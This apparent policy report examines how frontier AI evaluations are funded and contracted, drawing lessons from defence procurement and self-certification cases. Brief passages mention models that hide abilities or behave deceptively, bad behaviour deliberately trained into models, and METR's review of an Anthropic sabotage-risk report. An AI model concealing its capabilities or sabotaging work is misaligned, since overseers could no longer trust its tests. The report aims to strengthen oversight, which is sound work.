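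In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Toh and Gledhill (2025) report that retired military leaders warned that weapons might fail more often in combat as a result. Toh and Gledhill also criticised a Senate proposal for an alternative path that would have relied substantially on companies to test their own products and blurred the line between developmental and operational testing. They argue that this line is especially useful for AI, because companies often reveal little about how they trained a system, and officials need to know whether a failure is a fixable fault or a reason to stop.

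In 2018, the Army signed an agreement worth up to $22 billion for a Microsoft headset designed to show soldiers digital information over their view of the battlefield. Four years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials still had not defined the minimum level of user acceptance the headset had to reach. Without such a minimum, even an independent tester cannot say whether a product has passed.

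### Certifying costs

The government has let suppliers certify some facts about themselves, including their costs. Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 after revelations that contractors, mostly in defence, had overcharged. The act requires a supplier negotiating a large contract without competition to hand over its cost data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If the data turn out to be wrong, the government can reduce the price.

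The certificate covers facts, such as wages paid or a quotation from a subcontractor, but not judgement. A supplier can certify every invoice from its last missile and still be too optimistic about the cost of the next, so the law does little to prevent the low estimates behind many overruns. The law works best where auditors can later compare the certificate with the company's books.

Many suppliers never have to certify their data because their contracts are too small. Over the years, Congress has raised the contract size at which certification is required from $100,000 to $2 million. Toh and Gledhill report that TransDigm, which sells aircraft parts, arranged for 95 percent of its military contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 to fall below the threshold. The inspector general found that the high threshold and other loopholes had helped TransDigm make $20.8 million in excess profit.

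Commercial products are exempt from the requirement for certified data whatever their price, on the theory that the open market keeps their prices down. Over time Congress has widened "commercial" to include products of a type sold to the public. Palantir's Maven, software that helps commanders analyse drone and satellite images, qualifies even though the Army's version has to handle classified information. The Senate's defence bill for 2026 would have treated everything sold by "nontraditional" defence contractors as commercial. Both chambers also wanted to raise the limit for certified data to $10 million, and the final act, which became law in December 2025, did so.

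Toh and Gledhill argue that these changes leave officials with little protection when they buy military AI. A handful of companies sell the most advanced models, so officials have few prices to compare, and they increasingly buy AI without competition. Supporters of the changes reply that the rules slow purchases down and force companies to quantify intangible costs, such as software development. Toh and Gledhill answer that companies already track those costs and can charge the government for the paperwork.

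The case for certified data is stronger for spare parts than for AI models. Most of the proven overcharging involves parts, and an auditor can find out fairly easily what a soap dispenser costs to make. A developer may spend heavily to train a model and then sell it to millions of customers, so even honest records would not show how much of that cost the Pentagon should pay. The records would be more useful for work done only for the military, such as adapting a model to a classified network or testing it there.

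### Certifying cybersecurity

For years the Pentagon also let suppliers vouch for their own computer security. Since the end of 2017, companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to follow 110 security requirements, such as controlling who can log in and recording what users do. Suppliers agreed to these requirements by signing a contract, and usually nobody checked whether they complied.

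In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined about ten contractors and found that they did not consistently meet cybersecurity requirements. Some had weak passwords or did not ask users for a second proof of identity. In 2023 the inspector general summarised five audits from the previous five years, which found that contracting officials had repeatedly failed to set up ways to verify what contractors told them.

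From late 2020 the Pentagon required many suppliers to score themselves and file the result. Scores range from −203, for a company that meets none of the requirements, to 110, for one that meets them all. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, gave itself 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena.

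MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. The table lists this and other settlements over cybersecurity in defence contracts. Most of these organisations settled without admitting liability.

| Organisation | Year | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
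| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 |

Whistleblowers started all five cases. The act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives a security manager a reason to report a false score. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on someone inside the company who knows the score is false and is willing to risk a career to report it. The five settlements don't show how common false scores are, because a company may never be caught if its staff don't know about a false score or won't report it.

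The Pentagon decided to bring in outside assessors through a scheme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began adding to new contracts on November 10, 2025. In the first year most suppliers could still assess themselves, though officials could ask for an outside assessment. The rules set November 10, 2026 as the start of the second phase, in which many suppliers that handle sensitive information need an outside assessor's certificate to win a new contract. The scheme is due to apply in full from November 2028.

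The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. The Pentagon expects about 76,000 companies to need an outside certificate eventually, and estimates that each three-year cycle will cost a small company a little over $100,000. In late 2025, fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do the assessments. This shortage should make it harder for suppliers to shop around for a lenient assessor, but it also pressures assessors to work fast.

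A firm may not assess a company it has helped prepare in the previous three years, and the government checks the assessors' security. It is too early to know whether these safeguards will keep assessors strict. MORSECORP's consultant gave the company very bad news even though the company was paying it, so a paid outsider can be honest. But MORSECORP could leave the true score out of the official record for almost a year. Under the new scheme, the assessor files the result in a government database, although a company can still pay a different firm for a private practice assessment first.

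## Who pays for tests of frontier AI today, and under what contracts?

Developers probably pay for most testing of frontier AI, because they do most of it themselves. Before OpenAI or Google releases a model, company staff measure its skills, check its safeguards and try to get dangerous help from it. The companies pay for this work out of far larger research budgets, so outsiders can't tell what it costs. Funding for outside evaluators is easier to trace, and comes from developers, charitable donors and governments.

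### Developers

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it would bring in evaluators from the consultancy Accenture to work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will red-team models, test safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which examine whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. They will have access comparable to an employee's, which should let them observe a model during training and question the people who decide how to release it.

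The $1 billion is a planned investment, not the price of a set of tests. We can't tell from it whether Accenture will earn more by finishing a test early or by working on it longer.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly because no pooled or government source exists yet, though it thinks either would be better. She also notes that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation as well as in the evaluation work.

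A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it looks for evaluators that own no shares in the developer and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial part of that test. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3 percent of it. But Faculty is much smaller than its parent, and its managers could easily come to see Anthropic as a client they can't risk losing.

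Anthropic has also given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member team works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Some restriction of this kind is hard to avoid, because a full report could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and has held early discussions with several other organisations.

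Other developers may soon hire outside auditors too. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord on standards for reviewing their systems. Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Nobody had yet published the details, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would involve internal risk reviews and outside auditors.

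The six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on the dates below. The dates come from a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
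| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. It can also hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for its controls. Those standards are internal, so the auditor may end up checking the company against rules the company wrote itself.

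This is an issuer-pays arrangement, since each company hires its own auditor. Six of the world's largest technology companies had only four weeks to find auditors in a field with few experienced firms, so some may have to accept whichever firm is available.

### Donors

METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations from individuals and from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser. The UK government's AI Security Institute also supports it. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

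METR takes significant quantities of free tokens from developers. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, and developers normally charge for each one that a model reads or writes. At $10 per million tokens, an AI agent that works through 100 million of them costs $1,000 to run, and evaluators repeat their tests many times. A developer could stop providing free tokens, and METR would then have to pay for its tests and might lose access to unreleased models altogether.

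Salaries are another large cost. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, who founded METR, explains why it can't save money by hiring cheaper staff. Developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on fine details of training, so METR needs people who could otherwise work for a developer, and it has to compete for them with some of the best-funded companies in the world.

METR has made fundraising harder for itself to stay independent. Barnes had earlier been open to donations from developers' employees, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by them or at their direction. That excludes many people who are rich and worried about AI.

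Even so, the rule doesn't prevent every financial link with developers. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round, and he and his wife provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large donor to AI safety work. Neither link is evidence that a donor has interfered with a test. But an evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on people with a stake in that developer, even if they plan to give the proceeds away.

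Coefficient Giving is among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving is also a major donor to Epoch AI, which runs difficult benchmarks for AI models and lists the larger grants it receives in *Funders*. A few donors therefore support much of the field's independent expertise. If one of them stopped giving, several organisations would have to cut back at once.

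### Governments

The US government tests frontier AI through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, more recently CAISSI). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the Commerce Department that does not regulate AI. The centre cannot require developers to hand over their models, so it relies on agreements with them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models before release, with the centre leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The centre can test publicly downloadable models without an agreement, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

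Another concern is that the centre's staff report informally to the White House, bypassing their normal reporting line through the Commerce Department. If they do, political officials could learn of an awkward finding and ask for changes before it appears in any official report. The Pentagon's independent test office has some protection from this because it also reports to Congress.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, also by agreement with developers, and has considerably more money than the American centre began with. It gives some of that money to outside researchers, including other evaluators such as METR. It has also bought work from Faculty, the firm now leading Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic. That work gives Faculty useful experience, but it also means that the institute and Faculty are not entirely separate sources of advice.

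The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, buys much of its technical help from outside. In 2025 it invited bids in six lots, including one on biological and chemical weapons, one on cyberattacks and one on loss of control. Each lot had a maximum price, which limits what the Commission pays if the work proves harder than expected.

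The published sums are not all for the same thing. Some pay for a whole organisation and some for a single project.

| Who pays | Who receives the money | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Their work on embedded evaluation | At least $1 billion each over five years |
| The Audacious Project | METR | About $17 million, announced in 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million in general support, October 2026 |
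| Several funders | FAR.AI | Over $30 million in commitments, 2025 |
| UK government | AI Security Institute | £240 million in the 2025 spending review |
| European Commission | Outside technical advisers | Up to €9.08 million in the 2025 tender |
| US Congress | The US testing centre | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 |

If Anthropic spreads its $1 billion evenly, it will spend $200 million a year, 20 times what Congress allowed the US centre for 2024. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure is what it intends to spend, and it covers building up an industry as well as testing models. Still, a developer spending on this scale can do more than a small government office to decide which evaluators grow, which skills they learn and which kinds of test become normal.

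### Agreements without payment

Many of the US government's arrangements with AI companies involve no payment to the company. In February 2025 Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to developers, announced an agreement with the government's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. They would develop testing methods together, and developers could choose to have Scale test their models and share the results with the government. The agreement gave Scale a useful endorsement and the government access to more testing capacity than it had itself.

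Federal laboratories usually sign such deals with companies as cooperative research and development agreements. By law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but not money. The company therefore needs income from elsewhere, and an evaluator's most obvious customers are AI developers.

In June 2025, soon after the Scale agreement, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive left to run Meta's AI work. Like the Air Force's missile adviser Ramo-Wooldridge, Scale now had a backer that competed with the firms it might judge. Even if Scale tested Meta's rivals fairly, they would have good reason not to show it their unreleased models.

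Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created another kind of unpaid access. Officials first run classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not require developers to get a licence or permit before release.

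PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and that Trump delayed signing after industry pushback. Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of cyber tests, but it leaves little time to investigate an odd result. The order's tests also don't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

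Developers receive no payment under the order, and agencies must do their part with money Congress has already given them. A developer covers its own costs of supplying the model and answering questions, but it gets some free testing because officials can share their assessments with it. Neither side can bill the other for overruns, so the usual problems of cost-plus contracts don't arise. But an agency with too little money can test less, and the public might never know.

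Outsiders would have had trouble checking in any case. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. The government still had not published it a month later, when a coalition letter from ARI (2026), an AI policy group, urged the president to release it. The signatories supported the aim of safe innovation but objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models.

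### Prototype agreements and the 2025 Pentagon awards

The Pentagon pays AI developers, but mainly for AI rather than for certification. In 2025 it made awards worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Air Street Press' *The State of AI* (2025). When it announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the maximum. The work was to develop prototypes of AI tools for combat and office tasks.

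OpenAI's award was a fixed-amount prototype agreement, a type of "other transaction". Congress created other transactions so that the Pentagon could work with companies that don't want to follow ordinary procurement rules, such as those on cost accounting. The Pentagon and the company have wide freedom to write their own terms, and can agree on a fixed amount or have the government repay what the company spends.

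As in Cold War weapons development, a company that builds a prototype under one of these agreements can get the production contract without competing again, provided the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the company completed it successfully. This gives companies some reason to accept a poor deal on the prototype. The Pentagon is probably less tied to one supplier than it would be with a missile, because several developers sell similar models and it paid four of them at once.

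An agency could use the same form of agreement to buy evaluation, but it would have to show that it was paying for a prototype, such as a new method of testing whether a model hides its abilities. Routine testing of each new model would be harder to describe as a prototype.

### Why US agencies can't buy commercial testing on cost-plus terms

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires US agencies to buy commercial products and services at fixed prices, and bars contracts that repay the supplier's costs, including cost-plus. The reasoning, as with the exemption from certified cost data, was that the market already sets a fair price. This rule applies when an agency buys subscriptions to a chatbot that millions of other people use.

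Whether it also applies to AI evaluation depends on the service. Procurement rules broadly define a commercial service as a type that companies sell competitively, in substantial quantities, at market prices for particular tasks or results. A standard set of tests that an evaluator sells to many developers would probably qualify, but a year of classified red-teaming, using attack methods that no private customer could legally buy, probably would not, so an agency could reimburse the evaluator's costs for that work.

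The White House accord may therefore limit the government's own choice of contracts. Few companies now buy outside audits of frontier models, so an agency can plausibly argue that there is no established market. If six large developers start buying audits every year, and others follow, that argument will weaken, and an agency that hires the same auditors for similar work will find it harder to justify anything other than a commercial contract.

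Under a commercial contract for services, an agency can pay by the hour instead of a fixed price if it first establishes that no fixed-price contract would suit the work. The hourly rate includes the supplier's profit, and the supplier bears any costs above the contract's ceiling. An evaluator that charges $300 an hour for a red-teamer who costs it $240 makes a profit of $60,000 on 1,000 hours of work and $90,000 on 1,500.

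Below the ceiling, this resembles the percentage fee that Congress banned, because a longer job earns the supplier a larger profit. It is legal because the government agrees to the rate in advance instead of adding a percentage to whatever the supplier spends. The evaluator also keeps anything it saves on wages. If it can send a junior tester who costs $150 an hour and still charge $300, its profit more than doubles. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the evaluator doesn't earn more profit by taking longer or by using lower-paid staff.

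### Is any AI evaluation contract cost-plus?

No published contract for evaluating a commercial frontier model appears to be cost-plus. Developers pay Accenture and other auditors under private contracts. METR is funded mostly by donations, the American and British government testers have public budgets, and the European tender set maximum prices. OpenAI's Pentagon award was for a fixed amount and was not for evaluation. Private contracts could reimburse an auditor's costs, but the developer would pay the bill instead of the taxpayer and would have a strong interest in controlling it.

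The closest examples of cost-plus contracts for certifying AI are those held by federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), such as the Aerospace Corporation. MITRE, a non-profit that runs several FFRDCs, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute both work on testing AI for their government sponsors, who normally repay their costs. These contracts fund large staffs who do many kinds of work, so they are not payments for a certificate. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also paid for research on attacking and defending AI systems, and some of those contracts probably repay costs too.

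The comparison with Cold War arms contracts is therefore mostly about what could happen, since there are almost no cost-plus contracts for AI evaluations today whose effects could be studied. An agency that wanted a new and unpredictable kind of safety test could legally buy it on cost-plus terms through a research contract, a prototype agreement or an FFRDC. It would also have the usual reason to do so, because nobody can say beforehand how long it will take to find out whether a model is deceptive.

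### Laws that create demand for audits

Most outside evaluation is still voluntary. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and say how much they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by saying it used none. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits from 2026.

Illinois SB 315 goes further and calls for annual audits from 2028. A recurring duty does more to build a profession than a single pledge, because audit firms can hire and train people expecting clients to return each year. It also gives the firms a reason to keep those clients happy. The delay until 2028 allows time to develop standards, but a model that counts as frontier AI in December 2026 will be well behind by then.

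California's SB 813 would have the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which developers could choose whether to use. The state could set minimum standards for evaluators without running the tests or paying for them, but developers would need a reason to volunteer. A 2025 version of the bill offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Such a defence could be worth far more than the cost of the audit, so developers would be eager to get certified and less inclined to choose an evaluator that might refuse them.

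The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also creates some demand for outside evaluators. Developers that sign it agree to bring in qualified ones for models that pose the most serious risks. The code allows exceptions, including when a developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none, which could matter a lot while evaluators remain scarce.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, includes provisions on independent verification, transparency, whistleblower protection and the government's testing centre. It is dated June 2, the same day as the executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing. The two don't necessarily conflict, because a law can require a developer to hire a verifier without requiring permission to release a model.

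The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, focuses on standards, metrics and tools for evaluation. It would create less direct demand for auditors than requiring developers to hire them. But auditors need agreed measures before they can certify anything, and without them a developer required to buy an audit can choose the auditor whose measures suit it best.

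## What distortions should be expected when a government pays for AI evaluation?

Governments have bought too little evaluation of frontier AI for anyone to measure how payment distorts it, but the history of arms contracts suggests which distortions to look for. An evaluator can give the government less than it paid for by testing too little or by withholding what it finds, and a contract that prevents one may not prevent the other.

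### Low bids and thin tests

An evaluator that expects years of follow-on work has the same reason to underbid as a missile maker. It can promise to test a model for help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons, at a price that covers only the cyber tests properly. Missile makers that underbid usually ran over budget because the missile still had to fly, but an evaluator can always stay within budget by testing less thoroughly, since officials can't easily see that a test was shallow. It can send junior staff, or let an AI model make most of the attempts, and still submit a report with a chapter on each danger.

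Low bids should produce overruns under a cost-plus contract and less thorough testing under a fixed-price one. Overruns show up in the invoices, but to detect less thorough testing, officials would have to compare the test plan in the bid with the testers' logs. Evidence for this prediction would include evaluators regularly dropping parts of the plan after winning, or charging much more for the same tests the second time. A low price alone is weak evidence, since the evaluator may have found a cheaper way to test.

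Some low bids would be honest mistakes, because the winner's curse affects evaluators too. Evaluators may find it harder to correct for than road builders do, because a road builder can learn from hundreds of similar jobs, while the last model an evaluator tested may be a poor guide to the next.

A developer paid to certify its own model has no rival to underbid. It might still ask for very little, because the certificate helps it sell the model. It would make up the difference from its other customers, without needing overpriced changes or follow-on contracts from the government. The warning signs would be a price that rises after agencies come to rely on the model, or a certificate that covers less with each new version.

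### What followed the near-free AI offers

US agencies have already bought AI chatbots, though not evaluations, at very low introductory prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, arranged the deals under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each, and it soon offered Claude at the same price. In September GSA advertised xAI's Grok models at $0.42 per agency. The first deals for three of the models ran out in the autumn of 2026.

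| Model | First price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage-based prices from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage-based prices, announced October 27, 2026 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same offer, extended to February 28, 2027 |

Under usage-based pricing, an agency pays for each token its staff use. If those tokens have a list price of $2 million a year, the agency's bill rises from $1 to $1 million for ChatGPT, or $1.2 million for Claude. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI softened the change by waiving a fee of $15 per user per month. The waiver would save an agency with 10,000 users $1.8 million a year. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that agencies may struggle to predict their bills, partly because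 a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings and says they expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The actual savings depend on how many of those employees would have had the tools at full price.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, warned that agencies would lose their bargaining power before renewal. She said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* that staff build habits and projects around a tool, so switching is painful even when nothing technical prevents it.

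The Department of Health and Human Services soon provided an example. It had switched off Claude earlier in 2026, after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, an employee at the department's Food and Drug Administration said the decision would undo 18 months of work. By October the department was planning to buy Claude without a competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the department said in its notice that only Claude would meet its need to keep its existing Claude service running. Tillipman read this as an admission of dependence, and pointed out that the notice described fairly ordinary chatbot services.

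These renewals are mixed evidence of buying in. The price of two products rose sharply after millions of people had started using them, and at least one department said it could not switch in time. But the developers had never hidden that the first prices were temporary, and the later prices are still well below list price. Google has kept its offer open, extending it for a second time (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The health department also plans a later competition among several suppliers. The Food and Drug Administration had already begun moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini, whereas the Air Force had no such alternative to Lockheed in 1970.

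### Dependence on private tests

An evaluator could be harder to replace than a chatbot, because evaluators have to keep good tests secret. If a developer can train its model on the questions, a high score means very little. An agency may therefore end up owning a series of scores but not the test.

Suppose a model family scores 20, then 35, then 60 over three years on one evaluator's private cyber test. A new evaluator then gives the next model 45 on its own test. Officials can't tell whether the model is weaker or the test is harder, so they have a sensible reason to keep the old evaluator and pay what it asks. The health department's argument for keeping Claude would apply here almost exactly.

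Evidence that a government depends on one evaluator would include contracts renewed without competition for the sake of continuity, and prices that rise faster than the cost of staff and computing. Neither would prove that the evaluator was exploiting its position, because its tests might be the best available. Officials could check whether they are by having two evaluators test the same model for a year. Without this comparison, officials would not know how much they would lose by switching.

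If the certifier is an AI developer, the government depends on it from the start, and the developer may also choose the pass mark. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI developers and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions. It contrasts them with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether the public should bear it. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

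Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military uses, and a single number would be hard to apply to a chatbot that does thousands of different things. But they identify a distortion that better tests can't correct, because a developer could run every test honestly and then decide that a worrying score was acceptable. If the pass mark moved each time a new model was about to miss it, that would be strong evidence of this distortion.

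### More tests that find little more

In evaluation, gold-plating would mean running needless tests. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, these tests don't raise the evaluator's fee, but they keep its staff employed and make it look more capable when it bids again, much as extra engineers did for the arms makers Scherer studied. Officials may not object, because a long report is easy to defend if something goes wrong. They may also have to set the budget after the evaluator has designed the tests. In Rogerson's model, that order of decisions leads to excess quality.

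An illustrative example shows how little the extra tests can be worth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the tests catch 40% of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 models like this, 100 have a flaw. The tests catch 40 of those, so 960 models pass, 60 of them flawed. A pass therefore leaves a 6.25% chance of a flaw. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before testing and d is the share of flaws that the tests catch, the chance after a pass is

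p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

| Testing | Flaws caught | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | 40% | 6.25% |
| Twice the hours, on near-duplicate tests | 42% | 6.05% |
| Twice the hours, on unrelated tests | 64% | 3.85% |
| Much better tests | 80% | 2.2% |

The 64% assumes that the added tests also catch 40% of flaws, including 40% of those the basic tests missed. The unrelated tests reduce the risk by 2.4 percentage points and the near-duplicates by only 0.2, though both double the hours and cost the same. An official who judges thoroughness by hours or pages can't distinguish the two kinds of test.

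To test this prediction, an agency could record which flaws each test found that the others had missed. If the number of tests doubled but the number of distinct flaws found hardly changed, the extra tests would look wasteful, unless the models had become safer. Planting known flaws in a model would help to distinguish wasteful tests from safer models, because the agency would know how many planted flaws there were to find.

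Testing evaluators with planted flaws can overstate their ability if the flaws are easy to find. In a trial at Anthropic, auditors found bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called this unsurprising because the planted behaviour was common and easy to trigger, and said the results revealed little about whether the company would catch something rarer or more sophisticated. An evaluator could likewise report an 80% detection rate that applied only to easy flaws.

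Fixed-price contracts, unlike cost-plus ones, should push evaluators towards cheap, standard tests. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) worry in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluation could become a commodity, with checklists replacing scientific care. A checklist can also be long without revealing much, so the number of tests alone does not show whether the contract was fixed-price or cost-plus.

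Developers could add tests most cheaply because they can automate them and already know which ones their model passes. A developer paid on cost-plus terms would also supply its own computing power, and officials would have to judge whether it charged a fair price, with few outsiders able to advise them.

### When would an evaluator report a flaw?

An evaluator that has found a serious flaw can report it and risk losing future work, or hide it and risk exposure. Suppose that reporting the flaw adds a chance r of losing work that would bring a profit of V. If the evaluator stays silent, there is a chance q that someone later exposes it, at a cost of P. An evaluator that cared only about money would report the flaw if

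q × P > r × V

For example, reporting a flaw might carry a 50% chance of losing work worth $20 million in profit, an expected loss of $10 million. If concealing it has a 20% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $50 million for the expected penalty to outweigh that loss. Many evaluators would report a dangerous flaw even if it meant losing money, so this condition describes the contract's incentives, not how any particular person will behave.

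The penalty includes the fine and every other loss that follows exposure. If exposure would also end the $20 million of future work, a fine of just over $30 million would be enough. But a small evaluator may not have $30 million, in which case the fine would bankrupt it and a larger one would not deter it any further.

When a government pays for an evaluation, the direction of the bias depends on what the agency wants to hear. An agency whose staff rely on a model may not want to hear that it is unsafe, so lock-in to a developer can make an outside evaluator less candid even if the developer pays the evaluator nothing. An agency in a dispute with a developer might prefer bad news, and an evaluator that wanted to please it would exaggerate the model's risks. A good test would be to compare reports on the same model written for an agency that depends on the developer and for one that is hostile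 to it. Where the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, Kalkar and colleagues expect leniency, because a lenient evaluator is more likely to win repeat business.

A developer certifying itself usually has far more at stake. If failing would delay a launch and certainly cost it $500 million in profit, and a false certificate had a 20% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter it from lying. Self-certification is less hopeless than this suggests, because the developer can often fix the flaw before it signs the certificate, and it may face lawsuits and lose customers if a flaw it hid later hurts someone.

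The condition does not include the share ratio. The type of contract affects how hard the evaluator looks for flaws, but once it has found one, fixed-price and cost-plus contracts normally pay it the same whether or not it reports the flaw. A fixed price could discourage reporting slightly if the evaluator then had to run more tests at its own expense. In the example, $500,000 of follow-up tests would raise the required penalty from $50 million to $52.5 million. Without those tests, reducing the chance of losing the work after reporting from 50% to 10% would lower the required penalty to $10 million. Honesty depends much more on who decides about renewal, who chooses the evaluator, and what happens when a concealed flaw is exposed than on the type of contract.

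Penalties for hiding flaws can also make an evaluator search less. An evaluator that intends to report whatever it finds still expects to lose $10 million if it finds a serious flaw, so it has a reason not to look where such flaws are most likely. The penalty doesn't apply to flaws it never knew about. Under a fixed-price contract, searching less would also save it money.

The government can't tell from a clean report whether the evaluator lacked effort or honesty. An evaluator that catches 80% of flaws but hides half of those it catches passes as many flawed models as an honest one that catches 40%, and in both cases a model that passes has a 6.25% chance of being flawed. An accident after a pass is weak evidence of either failing, since even a diligent and honest evaluator misses some flaws. Better evidence would be a log showing that testers had seen the flaw, or a draft that described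 it as more serious than the final report did.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best-documented recent case is a review by METR, the donor-funded evaluator. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

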